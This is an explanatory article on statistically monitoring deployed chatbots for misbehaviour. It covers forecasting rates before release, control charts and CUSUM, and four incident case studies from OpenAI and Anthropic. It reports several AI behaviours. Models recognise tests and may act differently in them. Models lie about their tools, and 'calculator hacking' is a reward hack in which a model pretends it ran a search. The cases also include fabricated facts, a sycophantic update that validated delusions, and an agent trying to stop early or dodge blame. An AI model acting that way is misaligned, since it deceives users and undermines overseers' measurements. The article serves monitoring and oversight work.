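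Comparing the new version with a group kept on the old one can't reveal a fault in something both versions share, such as an inline check. A company also can't keep that group forever, particularly if the new version fixes something dangerous.

### Forecasting the rate before release

A forecast gives a team an expected rate for a new version's first day, when there is no history to compare with. Ordinary safety tests are a poor basis for this forecast because test writers deliberately choose difficult prompts, and models often recognise tests and may behave differently in them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test, it classified 99% to 100% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

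Their alternative, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw a uniform sample of turns from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to the user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet named.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the judge model, and measure how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
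5. After release, run the same judge with the same instructions on real traffic and compare.

Because the fourth step fixes the judge's instructions, a change in the judge can't pass for a wrong forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The sample excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't apply to them.

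They first checked whether the simulation could predict if a rate would rise or fall. For comparison, they used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The tests cover nine categories of forbidden content, so three releases gave 27 changes to predict. Thirteen were large, meaning the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the tests in 7 (54%).

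That gap is impressive, but it rests on only 13 cases, nine of them from earlier releases that the researchers analysed in retrospect. Three of the tests' six misses were in extremism, where no model had failed a single test prompt, so the tests could not predict a change in either direction. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right 20 times and the tests 16.

The simulation did less well against a simpler baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay where it was under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was closer than the baseline's in 11 of the 20 categories, but on average it was no better (p = 0.66, so chance could easily account for the result). Many rates had hardly changed, so the old rate was already a good forecast for them. The simulation was also biased, and the bias caused the most error in those categories. Among the 11 categories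 where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8.

Four of the categories show how differently it could turn out. The rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
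| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, but a forecast shouldn't be the only baseline. A team that compared the real rate only with the forecast would have found nothing to report, even though the model was lying about its tools three times as often as its predecessor.

The worst forecast in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. A user who asks for a figure may then think the model looked it up. The paper classes this as reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a model credit in training without doing what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers say their search would have found it before that release. For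 GPT-5.4 they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high and much closer to the old rate of 11.0 than to the forecast.

To find the cause of the error, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite responses in conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the simulation. Such differences accounted for most of the largest errors, apparently including calculator hacking. The change in what users asked mattered less, and with a perfectly realistic simulation the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated the simulated responses with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. Calculator hacking depends on a browser tool, so a difference in software could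 plausibly affect it. The researchers do not explain why the model learned the behaviour.

For the forecasts in the table, the researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison. The simulation never beat the old rates by more than chance could explain.

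OpenAI puts the forecast's median error at a factor of 1.5 and says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. That error is small enough for the forecast to help in deciding whether to release a model, but too large for a daily alarm. If a team expects 100 cases a day and the true number is 150, the alarm will go off on almost every ordinary day. It makes more sense to use the forecast for the first few days and then replace it with measured rates, while still comparing those with the old version's.

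OpenAI has used such forecasts in a real release, estimating in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that about 0.056% of the model's responses would break the harassment policy. The estimate did not account for the other safeguards around the model, so OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower. A team that used this figure as a baseline without adjusting it could therefore miss a modest rise. OpenAI also compared GPT-5.4's simulated rates with its real ones and reported "sometimes significant biases" in the estimates.

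### A fixed limit and a running total

Once a team has a baseline, it needs a rule for deciding when a count is too far from the baseline. Walter Shewhart devised the classic rule, the control chart, at Bell Labs in the 1920s for use in factories.

If misbehaviour occurs independently in different conversations, and rarely, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution. The variance of this distribution equals its mean, so a series that averages *c* cases a day has a standard deviation, or sigma, of √*c*. The usual limits lie three sigma from the mean:

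upper limit = *c* + 3√*c*

lower limit = *c* − 3√*c*

When samples vary in size, Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) gives limits for the rate instead. These are λ ± 3√(λ ÷ *n*), where λ is the expected number of cases per unit of traffic and *n* is the number of units in the sample.

Suppose the fake-review team now samples 50,000 conversations a night. At the baseline of 20 in 10,000 it expects 100 cases, so sigma is 10 and the limits are 70 and 130. A count under 70 is also worth investigating, because the judge model or the logging may have broken.

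This chart treats each day separately. Ten days in a row at 115 would be very strange, but none of them would cross the limit. NCSS's *C Charts*, a manual for statistical software, warns that the chart is poor at detecting gradual trends and small shifts.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the small excesses together. It first converts each count *x* into a number of sigmas from the mean:

*y* = (*x* − *c*) ÷ √*c*

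It then updates a running total *S*:

new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + *y* − *k*)

The chart raises an alarm when *S* passes a limit *h*, commonly set to 5. The allowance *k* is half the shift the team wants to detect quickly. For a shift of one sigma, *k* is 0.5, so an ordinary day usually lowers the total. The floor at zero stops a run of good days from building up a negative total that could hide later bad ones. A second total, with the sign of *y* reversed, tracks falls.

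In the invented series below, a faulty instruction goes live on day 4 and engineers withdraw it overnight. From day 9 the true rate drifts upwards by two cases a day.

| Day | Cases | *y* | CUSUM total | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | −0.4 | 0.0 | |
| 2 | 107 | 0.7 | 0.2 | |
| 3 | 98 | −0.2 | 0.0 | |
| 4 | 135 | 3.5 | 3.0 | Fixed limit |
| 5 | 97 | −0.3 | 2.2 | |
| 6 | 102 | 0.2 | 1.9 | |
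| 7 | 89 | −1.1 | 0.3 | |
| 8 | 99 | −0.1 | 0.0 | |
| 9 | 105 | 0.5 | 0.0 | |
| 10 | 98 | −0.2 | 0.0 | |
| 11 | 111 | 1.1 | 0.6 | |
| 12 | 106 | 0.6 | 0.7 | |
| 13 | 114 | 1.4 | 1.6 | |
| 14 | 109 | 0.9 | 2.0 | |
| 15 | 119 | 1.9 | 3.4 | |
| 16 | 112 | 1.2 | 4.1 | |
| 17 | 121 | 2.1 | 5.7 | CUSUM |
| 18 | 117 | 1.7 | 6.9 | CUSUM |
| 19 | 126 | 2.6 | 9.0 | CUSUM |
| 20 | 122 | 2.2 | 10.7 | CUSUM |
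| 21 | 129 | 2.9 | 13.1 | CUSUM |
| 22 | 133 | 3.3 | 15.9 | Both |

The fixed limit catches the jump on the day it happens, while the CUSUM never reaches 5 and no longer reflects the jump by day 8. The CUSUM catches the drift first, raising an alarm on day 17, five days before any count passes 130.

The CUSUM also gives a rough date for when the trouble started, which engineers can use to narrow down which of their changes to examine. Its total last rose above zero on day 11, two days after the drift began. The seven counts from day 11 to the alarm average 113, which is a reasonable first estimate of the new level.

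One series is weak evidence of how the two charts perform on average. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the average number of points before each chart raises an alarm, assuming that the data follow a normal distribution.

| True shift | Three-sigma limit | CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 sigma | 155 | 38 |
| 1 sigma | 44 | 10 |
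| 3 sigma | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With 100 expected cases, a one-sigma rise is 10%. The fixed limit would take about six weeks to detect it, while the CUSUM would take ten days. The fixed limit is slightly faster for large jumps, so people often run both charts on the same series.

The chapter also describes restarting the CUSUM at half its limit, instead of at zero, after a repair. This cuts the average wait to detect a one-sigma shift from 10.4 points to 6.4, so the team learns sooner if the repair failed. False alarms become slightly more frequent, rising from one in 465 points to one in 430.

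These limits are too narrow if cases arrive in bunches. Suppose fake reviews come in batches of five because the people who want one usually want several. The mean is still 100, but sigma is √500, or about 22, so the count will pass 130 on about 9% of ordinary days. The team can count accounts instead of conversations, or measure sigma from the spread of its counts over some quiet weeks.

### How many cases the sample must contain

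The smallest change a chart can detect depends on the number of cases expected in the sample. Sampling more conversations helps only because it raises that number. The table below gives the chance that a three-sigma limit catches a lasting rise on its first day.

| Expected cases | Alarm at | Rise of 20% | Rise of 50% | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 or more | 2% | 12% | 53% |
| 100 | 131 or more | 17% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
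| 1,000 | 1,095 or more | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With 10 expected cases, the upper limit is 10 + 3√10, or about 19.5. If the rate doubles, the count averages 20, so it passes the limit only about half the time. With 100 expected cases, the limit is 130, and if the rate doubles, the count averages 200, far above it.

At a prevalence of 0.01%, a team has to label about a million conversations a day to detect a doubling within a day. A team that labels only 100,000 a day has about a 90% chance of catching a lasting doubling within three days. It would almost certainly catch it from the weekly total, which should be about 70 cases at the normal rate. A week's delay is probably acceptable for a fault that makes a chatbot slightly rude.

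The formula becomes unreliable for very small numbers. Quality Digest notes that these charts rest on a normal approximation that works best when the expected count is at least 4 to 6, so they perform better as quality gets worse. With one expected case a day, the upper limit is 1 + 3√1 = 4, and chance alone produces five or more cases about one day in 270, rather than the one in 740 that the normal curve implies. The lower limit is below zero, so the chart can't raise an alarm even if the behaviour disappears completely. A team can avoid the approximation by calculating the Poisson probabilities directly. It hardly needs a chart for the most serious behaviour, since a single case is reason enough to investigate.

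### Two hundred series at once

A company rarely watches only one series. OpenAI's 20 categories, divided among ten languages, would make 200.

If a team monitors 200 series and nothing is wrong with any of them, limits that a healthy series crosses on 5% of days will produce ten false alarms a day on average, or 3,650 a year. Three-sigma limits, which a healthy series crosses on 0.27% of days, will produce an average of 0.54 a day, or about 200 a year. That is manageable, but at least one series will still raise a false alarm on 42% of days. An analyst who searches all 200 charts for something odd will therefore often find it, and can easily think of a story to explain it.

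The standard correction is to set an acceptable false-alarm rate for the whole set and divide it among the series. To keep the chance of any false alarm to 5% a day, each of the 200 series is allowed a 0.025% chance, which puts the limits at about 3.7 sigma. Williams and colleagues divided a 5% error allowance in the same way when they considered how many unknown kinds of misbehaviour their search might have missed. They allowed for up to ten kinds and gave each 0.5%.

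Widening the alarm limits means missing more real increases. With 100 expected cases, the chance of catching a 50% rise on its first day falls from 95% to 86%. With ten expected cases, the chance of catching a doubling falls from 53% to 36%. Detection worsens most in slices with few expected cases, such as those for languages with few users.

Drawing a second sample is often better than accepting this loss of sensitivity. The team can keep the 5% limits as a first screen and draw a fresh sample of the same day's traffic for each series that crosses them. About nine or ten of the ten daily false alarms will disappear, and the extra labelling covers only ten series instead of 200. A fresh sample removes false alarms caused by chance in the sampling, but not those caused by an error that the judge model repeats.

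Looking at which series move together also helps. If 40 of 200 series cross a three-sigma limit on the same day, that is too many to be chance. They probably have a common cause, such as a new version of the judge or a change to the instructions, and the team should investigate them as one event. If one behaviour rises only in Korean, it may be a real fault limited to that language or a false alarm caused by chance.

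### When the traffic changes and the model doesn't

Besides chance, a rate can rise because of a real change that has nothing to do with how the model behaves. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, notes more generally that a change in a model's outputs does not by itself show that its performance has worsened.

Suppose a product is used for office letters and advertising copy. Fake reviews occur in 2 of every 100,000 conversations about letters and 20 of every 100,000 about advertising. Advertising then grows from 20% to 30% of the traffic.

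| | Letters | Advertising | Total per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% × 2 = 1.6 | 20% × 20 = 4.0 | 5.6 |
| After | 70% × 2 = 1.4 | 30% × 20 = 6.0 | 7.4 |

The total rises by 32%, although the model treats both kinds of request exactly as it did before. People do get more fake reviews from the model, so a team concerned with harm should care about the 7.4. But engineers who look for a fault in the new version will waste their time.

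The remedy is to apply the new rates to the old mix. Here that gives 80% × 2 + 20% × 20 = 5.6, so the whole rise came from the change of mix. Statisticians call this standardisation, and it can also reveal a rise that a change of mix hides. If advertising shrinks from 30% back to 20% while the model becomes 32% more likely to write fake reviews in both uses, the overall rate stays at 7.4 and no alarm sounds. But the standardised rate, with advertising held at 30%, rises from 7.4 to 9.8.

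Standardisation corrects only for differences the team has recorded. If advertisers switch from shampoo to diet pills and the product logs both as advertising, the rate for advertising may rise even though the model responds to each kind of request as before. Finer categories would help, but each would contain fewer cases. A new use has no share in the old mix, so the team has to report it separately.

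Weekly cycles are recurring changes of mix. Suppose the team samples 50,000 conversations every night and finds about 120 fake reviews on weekdays, when people are at work, and 50 on Saturdays and Sundays. The average is 100, and a chart with limits of 70 and 130 will raise a false alarm nearly every weekend and on about one weekday in six. It will also miss a doubling of the weekend rate, because the count would only rise to the average of 100. With separate baselines for weekdays and weekends, the upper limit for weekends becomes 50 + 3√50, or about 71, so a doubling to 100 would raise an alarm.

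Slower cycles, such as exams and holidays, are harder to account for because the team needs counts from the same season in earlier years, which it may not have saved. Williams and colleagues faced a related problem when they selected old conversations for their forecasts. They drew from a long period, partly to limit seasonal effects, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better.

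News can shift the rate at any time. After an earthquake, people may ask a chatbot to write appeals for donations, and some of those people will be running scams. The number of scam messages then jumps, although the model is no more likely to write one when asked. A calendar marked with elections, disasters and product launches helps analysts recognise such a jump. A matching event shouldn't cancel the alarm, though, because the scams are real and a faulty release may fall on the same day. If some users are still on the old version, the team can check whether the rate jumped for them too. A similar jump in both groups suggests that the news caused it.

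Without such a group, the team can still separate changes in the model from changes in its traffic by using a step from deployment simulation. The team keeps a fixed set of old conversations, has the current model write the next response in each, and counts the misbehaviour. Because the conversations never change, weekends, seasons and news can't cause a rise in this count. The team also needs the live count, because the fixed set doesn't show how the model handles requests about the earthquake. If the live count rises and the fixed-set count stays level, the traffic is the more likely cause. However, the calculator-hacking forecast suggests that a replay can miss behaviour that depends on tools.

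## Tracing a changed rate to its cause: four documented cases

When an alarm sounds and a change in the traffic doesn't explain it, the team has to find out which of the company's own changes is responsible. The search has five steps:

1. Confirm the change. Draw a fresh sample, and have the current judge model relabel some older conversations, in case the judge or the logging changed and the product didn't.
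2. Cut the rate by slice to see where the change is concentrated.
3. Match the start of the change to release dates. The list of releases should include standing instructions, server settings and routing as well as new models.
4. Reproduce the fault by running the same saved requests with and without the suspected change.
5. Undo the suspected change and check that the rate returns to its baseline.

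In the fake-review example, the ten extra reviews all came from conversations in Portuguese. Suppose that, for those users, the company had changed both the translation of the assistant's standing instructions and the servers that handle requests that week. The team runs 200 saved requests for reviews with each combination of old and new translation and servers. On either set of servers, the assistant refuses to pose as a customer in 180 of them with the old translation but only 90 with the new one. The team restores the old translation, and the nightly count falls back to about 20.

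Four published cases show that real searches for a cause are rarely this tidy. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't check much of it because they don't have the logs.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It hasn't published the underlying rates, so "goblin" may still have been rare after the increase.

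In March 2026, users and staff noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the mentions clustered among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy's standing instructions asked for playful language. It accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

To see how strong that concentration is, one has to compare the rate inside the slice with the rate outside it. If *s* is the slice's share of responses and *m* is its share of mentions, then

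ratio = (*m* ÷ *s*) ÷ ((1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *s*))

With OpenAI's figures, this is (66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5), or 26.7 ÷ 0.342, which is about 78. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The share of mentions is hard to interpret without the share of traffic. If Nerdy had produced 60% of all responses, the same 66.7% of mentions would give a ratio of only 1.3.

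A ratio of 78 helps engineers decide where to look, but it doesn't establish a cause. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk about fantasy games more often, and the playful instructions could have led to some mentions of goblins by themselves. OpenAI therefore examined how it had trained the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

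A reward with no preference would do so in about half of the datasets. The 76.2% figure is more convincing the more datasets there were, but OpenAI does not give the number. With 21 datasets, for example, 76.2% would be 16, and chance alone would produce a result at least that high only about once in 75 audits.

The reward accounted for the goblin mentions under Nerdy, but a third of all mentions came from other users. OpenAI found that during training, mentions rose in nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. It concluded that the habit had probably spread from Nerdy to the other settings. It also described how later training could reinforce the habit, because developers reuse some of a model's responses as examples for it to imitate, and the model learns to mention goblins more often if those examples contain them.

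OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's reasoning version dropped. The drop is weak evidence for the explanation, because moving everyone to settings with a low rate would remove about two thirds of the mentions whatever had caused them. GPT-5.5 provides better evidence. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and when it searched the training examples, it found many goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

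OpenAI removed the reward for later training and filtered out examples with creature words. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it could only add an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant, which suppresses the mentions in that product without changing the model. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on 28 April, a day before OpenAI published its explanation.

About four months passed between the first word count and the discovery about Nerdy. OpenAI doesn't mention trying to break down the November count by personality. If Nerdy users already stood out then, which the published figures don't show, a breakdown might have led OpenAI to the cause before it started training GPT-5.5.

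### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

A year earlier, OpenAI had dealt much faster with a more serious change in ChatGPT's manner. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when this didn't serve them. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

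Before release, the update had generally done well on OpenAI's prepared test sets, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test had seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and decided to release the update, a decision it later called wrong.

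Accounts differ on how clearly the testers had identified the fault. OpenAI says that they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The New York Times reported that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found the version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but managers approved it because users came back more often, according to The Decoder's summary in *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. If the newspaper's account is right, OpenAI had detected the fault before release and chose to trust the metrics.

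Those metrics were badly suited to detecting this fault, because flattery tends to raise ratings. The update also added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI used the same kind of clicks to judge A/B tests. If the model learned to flatter users to win approval, the flattery would therefore also improve its A/B test results.

The A/B test could still have revealed the fault if someone had checked the same conversations for how often the chatbot endorsed a bad idea. As an invented example, if a judge model labelled 2,000 responses from each group and found such endorsements in 4% from the old version and 8% from the new one, the counts would be 80 and 160. The standard error of the difference would be √(80 + 160), or about 15, so the gap of 80 would be more than five standard errors. Even a small trial would have been large enough to detect a doubling of that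 size.

After the release, OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. Meanwhile, users were posting examples of the chatbot supporting delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday the company had recognised the fault. It changed the standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback began only four days after the release did. The fault was conspicuous, it affected the default model, and the company had an older version ready.

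Restoring the whole previous version did not show which part of the update was to blame. OpenAI initially thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have together caused the problem. It believed they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Testing this properly would mean training a version of the model for every combination of changes, which is eight versions for just the three OpenAI names (user feedback, memory and fresher data).

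The rollback may also have restored a version with some of the same fault. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), which carries the New York Times article, dates one of the first signs to March, a month before the update. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders were receiving puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A handful of emails doesn't establish a rate, and a product with a fast-growing number of users will receive more strange emails anyway. But if both versions had the problem, an A/B test comparing them could not have shown it.

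### Three faults in Claude's servers

In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Claude, Anthropic's model, was giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults in the systems that run the model.

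One was a routing fault. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers distributed requests among servers unintentionally sent far more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

An overall average is a poor way to find a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. Suppose that 5% of normal answers contain a serious mistake, compared with 15% of answers from the wrong servers. The overall rate rises from 5% to 5.08%, and a team would have to label about 670,000 answers before a rise that small equalled three standard deviations. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the overall rate is 6.6%, and about 1,700 answers are enough. If the team records which type of server produced each answer,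 it needs only about 200 answers from the wrong type, in which it would find about 30 mistakes instead of the expected ten.

The routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some people had long runs of poor answers while others saw nothing unusual, so users could honestly disagree about whether Claude had got worse. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted. Among customers using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18%, and through Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

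A second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to servers that use Google's TPU chips. The model then occasionally produced characters that should have been very unlikely, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September. A simple count of unexpected characters would detect this kind of fault, and Anthropic has since added such a test to its release process.

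The remaining fault was much harder to reproduce. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picks one of the likely ones. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. On TPU chips, a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, and it happened to mask the bug. In late August they rewrote the code and, believing they had solved the underlying problem, removed the workaround, which exposed the bug.

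The same request could then work once and fail the next time. The behaviour also depended on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. A few successful attempts are weak evidence that a fault like this is absent. If it appears in one attempt out of 50, there is an 82% chance that ten attempts will all succeed. By the rule of three, the team would need about 150 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 50.

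Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug only in Claude Haiku 3.5, where it reversed the change on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing complaints that fitted the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, so it only suspects that the bug contributed to complaints about that model, but it reversed the change there too as a precaution.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests were noisy and didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. And when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to request routing, because such changes were routine. The deployments of the previous few days may also have seemed more likely causes, although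 Anthropic doesn't say so.

The company fixed the routing logic on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and needed until mid-September to finish deploying the fix.

### Three regressions in Claude Code

Complaints about Claude returned in March 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the model.

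| Change | In effect | Traffic affected | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sessions on the default setting | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions resumed after an hour idle | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction limiting the length of text | 16 to 20 April | Sessions with the new instructions | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

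The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen, and the company's tests had shown only a slight loss of quality. Users said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people left it on medium, and the company eventually restored the higher default.

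The deletion bug came from an attempt to reduce computation. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once. Instead, it did so again at every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. To users, the model seemed forgetful and repetitive.

Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the bug because their version of the product differed from the public one. An internal experiment interfered with their attempts, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. A tester also had to leave a session idle for an hour to trigger it. The bug had passed several code reviews and automated tests, and staff took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

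Afterwards, Anthropic gave the faulty code changes to its automatic code reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests a model could help narrow down a long list of suspect releases. However, Anthropic already knew which changes were faulty, and it doesn't report how many sound changes the reviewer would have wrongly flagged.

The length instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and normally 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic used a wider set of tests and ran ablations, removing one line of the instructions at a time and measuring the effect. One of the tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

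A 3% drop is easy to miss. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of tasks, and a test has 500 tasks for each version. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500), or about 3 percentage points, so chance alone could produce a 3-point drop. For the drop to equal three standard errors, the test would need about 4,800 tasks per version. Comparing both versions on the same tasks reduces that number, because differences in task difficulty then largely cancel out. Anthropic does not give the size of its test or say whether its 3% means percentage points. The wider set of tests also made a chance drop somewhere more likely, but two models showed the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

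### What an outside user could and couldn't find

While Anthropic was investigating, a user analysed the records that Claude Code leaves on its customers' computers. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) is a version of the analysis, which Claude wrote from the data. Press reports attribute the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, who had posted it as a complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub. It covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool uses between 30 January and 1 April.

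Its most useful measure was how many files the agent read per edit. An agent that edits code without first reading the surrounding files is more likely to break something. The ratio fell from 6.6 reads per edit before mid-February to 2.0 after 8 March. Over the same period, the share of edits to files that the agent hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

The analysis linked this decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users, which Anthropic rolled out between 5 and 12 March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny) replied that this change affected only the display, not how much the model reasoned. He pointed instead to the lower effort default, which had arrived a day or two earlier. If he is right, the analysis matched the dates but picked the wrong change, because two had happened in the same week. Customers have no full list of releases and can't switch most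 of them off to check.

The three changes that Anthropic later named don't explain all of the decline either. Reads per edit had already fallen from 5.2 to 2.8 between the weeks beginning 9 and 16 February, before any of those changes. Cherny mentioned an earlier change that could have contributed. From 9 February, with the release of Opus 4.6, the model set the length of its own reasoning. In one user's transcripts, he found that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up. At his suggestion, the user switched off the new mode, but soon reported similarly poor results. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't list the new mode as a cause, so the February decline remains unexplained.

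The user, benvanik, had also changed how they worked, and describes running at most three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. The published percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and 15,000 in the bad one. Some kinds of work may need fewer reads per edit, so a change in the mix of work could explain part of the fall.

Some other evidence in the analysis is weaker still. A small program caught phrases in which the agent tried to stop early or avoid blame. It fired 173 times in 17 days, and never before 8 March. But the user had added each phrase after an incident, so the list naturally fits the period it came from. The analysis also broke the data down by hour of the day to look for signs that Anthropic was rationing computing power. The highest hourly estimate of reasoning was based on only 13 samples.

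Other outside measurements disagreed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites the head of the security company TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. She also cites Veracode, another security company, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Veracode was comparing models, so its figures may not reflect faults in the software around them. Nolan also reports continuing speculation that the real cause of the decline was a shortage of computing power. Anthropic denies that it deliberately degrades its models, and there isn't enough published evidence to settle the matter.

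### Who noticed first, and what would have been faster

The last column of this table is inference. None of the companies has shown that the measure would have worked, although some have since adopted something similar.

| Case | First to notice | Delay | Measure that might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Users and a safety researcher | About four months from first count to cause | Word counts split by personality setting |
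| Sycophantic update | Expert testers, before release | Four days from release to rollback | Share of bad ideas endorsed, in both A/B groups |
| Claude's servers | Users | 30 days from routing fault to fix | Rate of mistakes by type of server |
| Claude Code | Users | 34 days for the effort setting, 15 for the deletion bug | Reads per edit, split by effort setting and idle time |

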